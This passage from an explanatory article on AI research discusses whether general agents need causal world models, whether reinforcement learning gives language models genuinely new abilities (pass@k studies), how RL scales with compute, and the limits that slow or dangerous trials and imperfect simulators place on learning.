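Critics can take these theorems as support for Pearl's view that general intelligence requires causal knowledge. A robot that can carry out every pushing task must have information about pushing somewhere in its policy, and becoming better at pulling is not enough to provide it. Defenders can reply that nobody has to build this information in, because any training that makes an agent general enough will also give it a world model. Silver and Sutton's agents would need such a model whether or not their designers planned for it.

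Richens and Everitt acknowledge that neither theorem shows such training exists, since both assume the agent is already competent. Rewarding an agent in many environments gives it an incentive to learn a causal model, but it cannot learn one that its training data do not determine. The robot with a million pulls is in this position. It will not meet the theorems' standard of competence, so they do not show what it has learned about causes.

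Richens and colleagues also point out that an agent needs less causal knowledge to succeed in one environment than to succeed after that environment changes. Suppose a switch on a box turns on a lamp and a heater at the same moment. An agent can achieve any goal involving the unaltered box without knowing whether the lamp's circuit powers the heater or the other way round. It needs to know this if someone removes the lamp, but a high score on many goals in the original box would not show that it does.

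Studies of trained networks are consistent with this. In 2022, researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello without showing it the board or the rules, and it developed an internal representation of the board. Richens and Everitt describe how researchers could alter this representation and change the model's predicted moves to match, even for positions outside its training data. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes another study, in which networks learned to predict driving directions in New York City almost perfectly, but their internal maps were full of impossible streets and routes. Ordinary training can therefore produce either an accurate world model or an inaccurate one that is still good enough for the usual questions.

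### LeCun and the companies betting on other designs

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, thinks scaling language models will not produce human-level AI. His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA system compresses what it sees into an abstract description and then predicts the next description, rather than every pixel of the next frame as a video generator does. This lets it ignore details such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. LeCun wants to pair it with a system that acts, learns from the results and plans by comparing the predicted effects of different actions.

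This design builds in a way of learning rather than a causal model, so LeCun is closer to the defenders of learning than his criticism of language models might suggest. The system also has to learn what to leave out of its descriptions. If a JEPA system were trained only on examples of pulls, nothing in its training would lead it to keep information about stiffness, because stiffness makes no difference to a pull. If it were also trained on examples of people coiling ropes and leaning on sticks, it would need that information and could use it to predict a push.

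Transformer reports on LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, and several other ventures that doubt scaled language models are enough.

| Company | Where its systems would get causal knowledge | Money raised | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs (Yann LeCun) | Observation, and the results of actions | Over $1 billion | Robot using Meta's earlier V-JEPA 2 moved objects it had not seen before |
| World Labs (Fei-Fei Li) | Models that generate interactive scenes | $1 billion in 2026 | Realistic scenes with unreliable physics |
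| Odyssey (Oliver Cameron) | General-purpose world models | $310 million | Models that Cameron compares to GPT-2 |
| Ineffable Intelligence (David Silver) | The agent's own trial and error | Over $1 billion | No product yet |
| Unreasonable Labs (Yuan Cao) | A language model combined with explicit symbolic reasoning | $13.5 million | Design for a strong, light, flexible sheet |

The robot's success with V-JEPA 2 is evidence that a learned world model can apply familiar actions to new objects, but it doesn't show whether the model can handle new kinds of action, which would be a harder test. World Labs wrote that systems that generate scenes, including its own, show "what a viewer would see, not what is". Such a system could generate a realistic-looking rope that pushes a block across a table, when a real rope would go slack.

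These companies are hard to compare partly because they use "world model" for different things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers apply the term to video generators and learned simulators as well as to models that predict how an environment will change. The theorems about general agents concern only models that predict the results of actions, and producing convincing video does not show that a system has such a model.

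Cao's company comes closest to what Minsky and Pearl asked for, since it adds explicit concepts that the system can rearrange. According to the company, when an engineer asked its platform for a strong, flexible and light sheet, it proposed a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing, and the design worked. But when Transformer's writer and editor, who are not engineers, gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, it produced similar designs that looked passable to them. Scientists have published papers on such lattices for decades, so both systems could have drawn on existing work. None of these ventures has yet shown that its approach predicts the effects of untried actions better than a scaled language model does.

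### Telling built-in assumptions from learned ones

Researchers could test whether a machine needs built-in structure by training two systems on the same experience. One would be a plain neural network, and the other would include a hand-written model of solid and flexible objects. Neither would have been trained on human text. Both would see objects hang, sag, roll and break, but never see anyone push a flexible one. The researchers would then score each system's predictions of what happens when someone first pushes a flexible object.

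The informative result would be the change in the plain network's score as its experience became more varied. If its accuracy rose from 55% to 70% and then 85% with each tenfold increase in the number of kinds of object, the built-in model would reduce the experience needed, but learning could replace it. If the network stayed at 55% while the system with the built-in model scored 90%, critics would have good evidence that this kind of network could not learn the assumption from such experience.

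A high score for the plain network would still not prove that it had learned the assumption, because its design might happen to suit our world. Babies have built-in preferences of this kind. Transformer mentions that within minutes of birth, they prefer looking at blobs arranged like a face to looking at other patterns. To check for such a preference in the network, researchers could train a fresh copy in a simulated world with the opposite physics, where flexible objects transmit pushes but go slack when pulled, and other effects of flexibility change to match. This copy would never see a flexible object pulled, and the researchers would score its predictions for the first pull. If it did as well as the original network, the expectations about string must have come from experience. If it needed ten times as much experience to reach the same score, part of what looked like learning in the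 ordinary world would have been built in.

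## Whether the needed experience can be gathered

A robot that wrongly predicts the result of its first push can correct the prediction by pushing, whether engineers built the prediction in or the robot learned it. This reply to the critics works if the robot makes the push, gets a clear result and survives. Other experience is harder to gather, because the useful action may be one among millions, and some trials take years or could kill someone.

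### One chance in a million

RL adjusts a policy using the results of the actions an agent takes, so an action it never takes receives no feedback. Suppose a robot can open a latch only by making six moves in the right order, and at each step it picks the right move one time in ten. It will then open the latch on one attempt in 1,000,000. The chance that it succeeds at least once in 1,000 attempts is

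1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.1%.

The robot needs about 693,000 attempts to have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. At 30 seconds each, that is eight months of continuous work. Until the first success, the reward stays at zero, so it doesn't indicate which moves are better.

After the first success, learning can be fast. The common algorithm for language models samples a group of attempts at the same problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. A single success among 16 attempts therefore gets a weight of about +3.9, and each failure gets −0.26. If every attempt fails, the group doesn't change the model. Cai, Fang and colleagues point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) that this tends to happen on the problems where a model most needs a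 new way of reasoning.

Engineers can make the search easier by rewarding each correct move. The robot then has to find the right one of ten moves at each of six steps, instead of the right one of a million sequences. If practice raises its success at each step to 90%, it will open the latch on 53% of attempts. But either someone has to know which moves to reward, or the robot must have already practised them in other tasks.

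### When the training world is too small

Even an agent that has tried everything in its training environment may lack experience it needs elsewhere. In *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) argue that RL therefore depends on its data as much as supervised learning does. A supervised model learns from a fixed set of examples and has blind spots where the set has gaps. An RL agent collects its own examples, but its environment limits what it can collect. Most agents train in simulators because real-world trials are expensive and dangerous, and a simulator offers only the experiences its design allows.

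Jiang and colleagues give the example of a virtual assistant that answers questions, buys products and orders taxis. An assistant trained on a fixed set of tasks will go out of date as new products and events appear, however thoroughly it explored those tasks. They propose adding an outer loop to training that continually searches for new data or simulator settings. It should look for tasks at the edge of the agent's abilities, because an agent learns little from tasks it has mastered or tasks far beyond it.

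Their complaint that RL was largely confined to toy simulations is now dated, since developers apply it to language models on many kinds of work, though someone still has to build those tasks. Their argument that general intelligence requires endless exploration is weaker, because it depends on defining general intelligence as a system that keeps becoming more general, and such a system needs a supply of new tasks. A system that only had to match the range of things people can do might need to explore a great deal and then stop.

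### Does RL give language models new abilities?

Language models allow a direct test of whether RL finds solutions that a model would not otherwise have reached. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. To estimate it for one problem, they collect n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k answers includes a correct one:

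pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 answers out of 10 are correct, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The first figure measures how reliable the model is. With a large k, the measure indicates which problems the model can solve at all.

RL training on 2,000 mathematics problems raised a 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on those problems from 9.9% to 42.5%, but lowered its pass@256 from 67.2% to 64.3%. The same pattern appeared with other models, and in programming and visual problems. RL made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve, but slightly reduced the number they could solve with many attempts.

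Both changes can happen together. For example, a model that solves each of ten problems on 5% of its attempts has a pass@1 of 5%, but with 256 attempts at each problem it will almost certainly solve all ten. If training raises its success rate to 90% on six of them and reduces it to zero on the other four, pass@1 rises to 54% and pass@256 falls to 60%.

A model that makes hundreds of attempts may also guess a right answer. To check for this, Yue and colleagues took the hardest problems that the models had solved in a set of school mathematics questions and read the reasoning behind the correct answers. The original model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one correct answer had sound reasoning. They also found that a model could gain new abilities by learning from a stronger model's written solutions. They suggest that RL has trouble doing this because pretraining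 limits exploration as well as helping it. Pretraining makes some correct answers likely enough to find, but answers unlike those the model would normally write are mostly nonsense, so RL discourages them.

ProRL, a 2025 project by Liu and colleagues, supports the opposite conclusion. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), Liu and colleagues claim that prolonged RL finds solution strategies beyond the original model's abilities. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps, which took 16,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI processor running for one hour).

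In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) then tested the ProRL models, allowing up to 16,384 attempts on some tasks. Out of 3,404 questions, the second version solved 48 that the original model never solved, but failed on 175 that the original had solved. Some of these differences are due to luck, since a model may find a rare solution in one test and miss it in another, but luck alone should produce about as many gains as losses. The ProRL models still had an advantage on three kinds of puzzle at the largest number of attempts shown, so at least some of the gains were real.

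| Test | One attempt: before RL | One attempt: after RL | Many attempts: before RL | Many attempts: after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, training problems | 9.9% | 42.5% | 67.2% (256 attempts) | 64.3% |
| Yue and colleagues, new problems | 10.2% | 28.3% | 69.1% (256 attempts) | 63.9% |
| Wu and colleagues, graph colouring | 12% | 96% | 100% (2,048 attempts) | 100% |
| Wu and colleagues, leg counting | 4% | 28% | 40% (1,024 attempts) | 30% |

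Later studies have reached both conclusions. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model solved after RL but had got wrong before it when always choosing the most likely next token. Given 64 randomly sampled attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29. However, longer training did produce a modest improvement in reasoning.

*KARL* (2026) reports evidence of new abilities in a language model trained by RL on agent tasks. The trained model's best result in two attempts beat the original model's best in 16. But 16 attempts are too few to establish that the original could not solve a problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has an 85% chance of failing 16 times in a row. The experiment shows more clearly that RL can help a model with problems outside its training. The researchers left out of training every question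 that the original model failed to solve, and the trained model later solved some questions of this kind.

This qualifies a formal result cited in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), that algorithms of this type cannot make progress if the original model never produces a correct answer. They can't learn from a problem on which every attempt fails, but training on other problems also changes the model's answers to that one. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that RL could do this by improving the separate steps until the model can complete chains of reasoning that were previously absent. Practising the six moves in other tasks would help the robot with the latch in the same way.

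The effect of RL also depends on the model's earlier training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), applying RL directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model had first trained on worked solutions, RL only made its existing answers more reliable.

In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues found 20 problems near the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, trained the model on a teacher's solutions to them, and then applied RL to a larger set of problems. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. A few dozen worked solutions thus helped the models solve problems that they had not solved with RL alone. This favours learning from others' work before RL over Silver's plan for an agent that learns without any human examples.

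*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports that models fail to learn some problems even when their attempts reach a correct answer and earn a reward.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* calls the dispute "fundamental and unresolved". The measurements conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. RL mostly makes a model better at finding answers it could already reach with many attempts. It sometimes also lets the model find answers it couldn't reach before, especially when training is long or the model can combine familiar steps. Researchers have mostly tested this on models much smaller than the leading companies' best models, for which the balance could be different.

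Whether a model can already reach a solution is also a matter of degree. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that a program choosing tokens at random would eventually write any solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. An ability that appears once in 2,048 attempts is useful when a program can check all the answers, as in mathematics, but almost useless to a surgeon. Raising success on graph colouring from 12% to 96% would therefore matter a great deal in a task that allows one attempt, even if none of the solutions RL found were new to the model.

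### What more computing power buys

If RL improves with scale, developers might overcome some of these limits by spending more on it. In *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, used published results from OpenAI's reasoning models to compare training a model longer with RL to letting it write more reasoning before it answers. He concluded that a gain requiring 100 times as much computing power through longer reasoning typically requires 10,000 times as much through RL training.

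The early gains still added little to the total computing power used in training, because developers started with so little RL. Khatri and colleagues report that the RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used 3.75% as much computing power as its pretraining. Ten times as much RL would have raised the total by about a third. Another tenfold increase would have multiplied the total by about 3.5, and after that it would grow almost as fast as the RL. Ord expects further increases in RL to become impractical soon, so companies will have to rely on longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

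The research organization Epoch AI agrees with much of this in its February 2026 reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, but calls the data on RL scaling thin. It says RL has probably become much more efficient since the models Ord studied, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. Ord's ratio of 10,000 to 100 describes a few early models and may not apply to later ones.

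Khatri and colleagues measured the returns from RL directly, in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the results with an S-shaped curve,

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B),

where R is the success rate after C GPU-hours, R₀ is the starting rate, A is the ceiling and B controls how steeply the curve rises. C_mid is the point at which the model has made half of its possible gain. Suppose a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with C_mid at 1,000 hours and B equal to 1. It reaches 40% after 1,000 hours and 56% after 10,000, but still only about 60% after 100,000. Amodei's observation that each tenfold increase in RL adds about the same number of points could describe the middle of such a curve, but it would not hold near the top.

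The curve predicted performance well. When fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run, it closely matched the results up to 100,000. The ceiling varied by method, though. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%, and letting the model write longer answers also raised it. A larger model needed a sixth of the RL computing power to overtake one with 8 billion parameters. So a model that has stopped improving may have reached the limit of its size or training method rather than a limit on RL in general.

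*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that a model's performance after RL is predictable from how well it predicted text beforehand, so diminishing returns in pretraining carry over to RL. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size and training settings change predictably with computing power, but notes that few such studies exist. These results support Ord's view that returns diminish, but they don't establish how much the next improvement will cost.

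The curves also give little evidence about unfamiliar actions. Khatri and colleagues measured them on problems held back from the collection they used for training. They saw improvement on a separate mathematics contest too, but left a full study of generalization to others. *A Bear Case*, a forecast from early 2025, predicted that RL would produce tools that work reliably on fixed tasks but fail badly outside them. The rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games during 2026 counts against part of that forecast. The forecast's prediction about work that no program can easily check is harder to assess, because the games show exactly when a player has won.

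### Trials that are slow, dangerous or forbidden

More computing power doesn't make a patient recover sooner. If each drug trial follows people for ten years, a researcher who waits for the result before choosing the next drug can run only a few trials in a career. A government that changes its school system may wait a generation to see the effect on wages, and by then the economy will have changed too.

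Sometimes one bad result ends the learning. In the earlier example, the robot had 100 blocks to return and considered a rod and a string equally likely. Pushing first would save 300 points with a rod and waste 1 with a string, an average gain of 149.5. Suppose that pushing might also break the robot, which would lose 10,000 points. Pushing first is then worthwhile only if the chance of breaking is below about 1.5%.

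The robot can't learn its chance of breaking by pushing, because it needs to know that chance before the first push. Other robots could try first, but about 200 of them would have to push without breaking before an observer could be 95% confident that the risk was below 1.5%. If there is only one robot, or one planet, the estimate has to come from knowledge of how it works or from experience with something similar.

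Other trials would be unethical whatever their expected benefit. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of economists who need to know how skills relate to future demand for jobs before they design training programmes. The economists can run small trials, but they can't assign half a country to a school system they expect to fail. Researchers also couldn't order people to smoke to find out whether smoking causes lung cancer, so they combined other kinds of evidence with causal assumptions, and governments acted on the result. An RL agent in the same position would have to learn from existing records, which could be confounded, or from permitted trials that bear on the forbidden one.

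The premise that a learner cannot try every action that matters is therefore true in medicine and public policy, but much weaker in mathematics and programming. A computer can check a proof or run a program in seconds, a failure usually does no harm, and the outcome is real rather than simulated. RL's success in mathematics and programming is poor evidence of how well it would do where trials are rare.

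### What a simulator can answer

A simulator lets an agent make dangerous mistakes safely and learn from them quickly. In a simulator that ran 1,000 times as fast as the world, the robot with the latch could make its 693,000 attempts in about six hours. For games such as Go, a simulator can be exact because it follows the same rules as the game.

A simulated hospital would reproduce its builders' mistakes, just as a simulated world would if its builders forgot that string curls up. Suppose a programmer assumes that the benefits of the two drugs nobody has combined add together, and this gives a simulated recovery rate of 90%. With a million simulated patients, the agent would measure that rate to within about a tenth of a percentage point, even if the real combination were poisonous.

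We can still learn things from a simulator that its programmers didn't know. An engineer may understand every part of a bridge but be unable to foresee how the whole will move in a storm, and a simulator can calculate this from the rules for the parts. The accuracy of the calculation depends on whether those rules hold under conditions that nobody has tested, such as a wind stronger than any on record.

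Designers can also vary an assumption instead of choosing one value for it. The agent could train in many simulated hospitals, some where the drugs help each other and some where they form a poison. It might learn to give a tiny dose of the second drug first and check the patient's blood before continuing. This policy is sensible if the blood test can detect the reaction in time. But if none of the simulated hospitals includes a delayed reaction, the agent has no reason to wait for one. Widening the range of hospitals correctly requires new information from outside the simulator.

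### How people manage with few trials

People also face all of these limits. No doctor tries every combination of drugs, and people don't learn to avoid cliffs by falling off them. Yet most people deal with unfamiliar situations after few trials or none, and critics take this as evidence that people have something RL lacks. Pearl proposes that it is an inborn causal model, or a template for one.

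Defenders can answer that a person's own trials are only a small part of the experience behind a decision. Evolution supplied some of the rest, and other people pass on what they have found. Suppose that one person in a million discovers a useful technique each year. A village of 1,000 people would wait 1,000 years on average to discover it on its own, but in a world of 8 billion, about 8,000 people would discover it each year, and a single discovery could reach everybody in writing. A child who learns the technique at school after two attempts has benefited from a very long search. Pretraining gives a language model access to much of the same written record.

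This reply explains how both people and machines can avoid dangerous trials that someone else has already made. It does not answer Sutskever's point that people also learn quickly in subjects as recent as programming. It also doesn't help with actions that nobody has tried. People, too, have to rely on causal reasoning to predict the effects of those actions, and they are often wrong. Doctors' predictions about new drugs fail often enough that regulators insist on trials, so matching people is a much lower standard for a machine with a new drug than with a piece of string.
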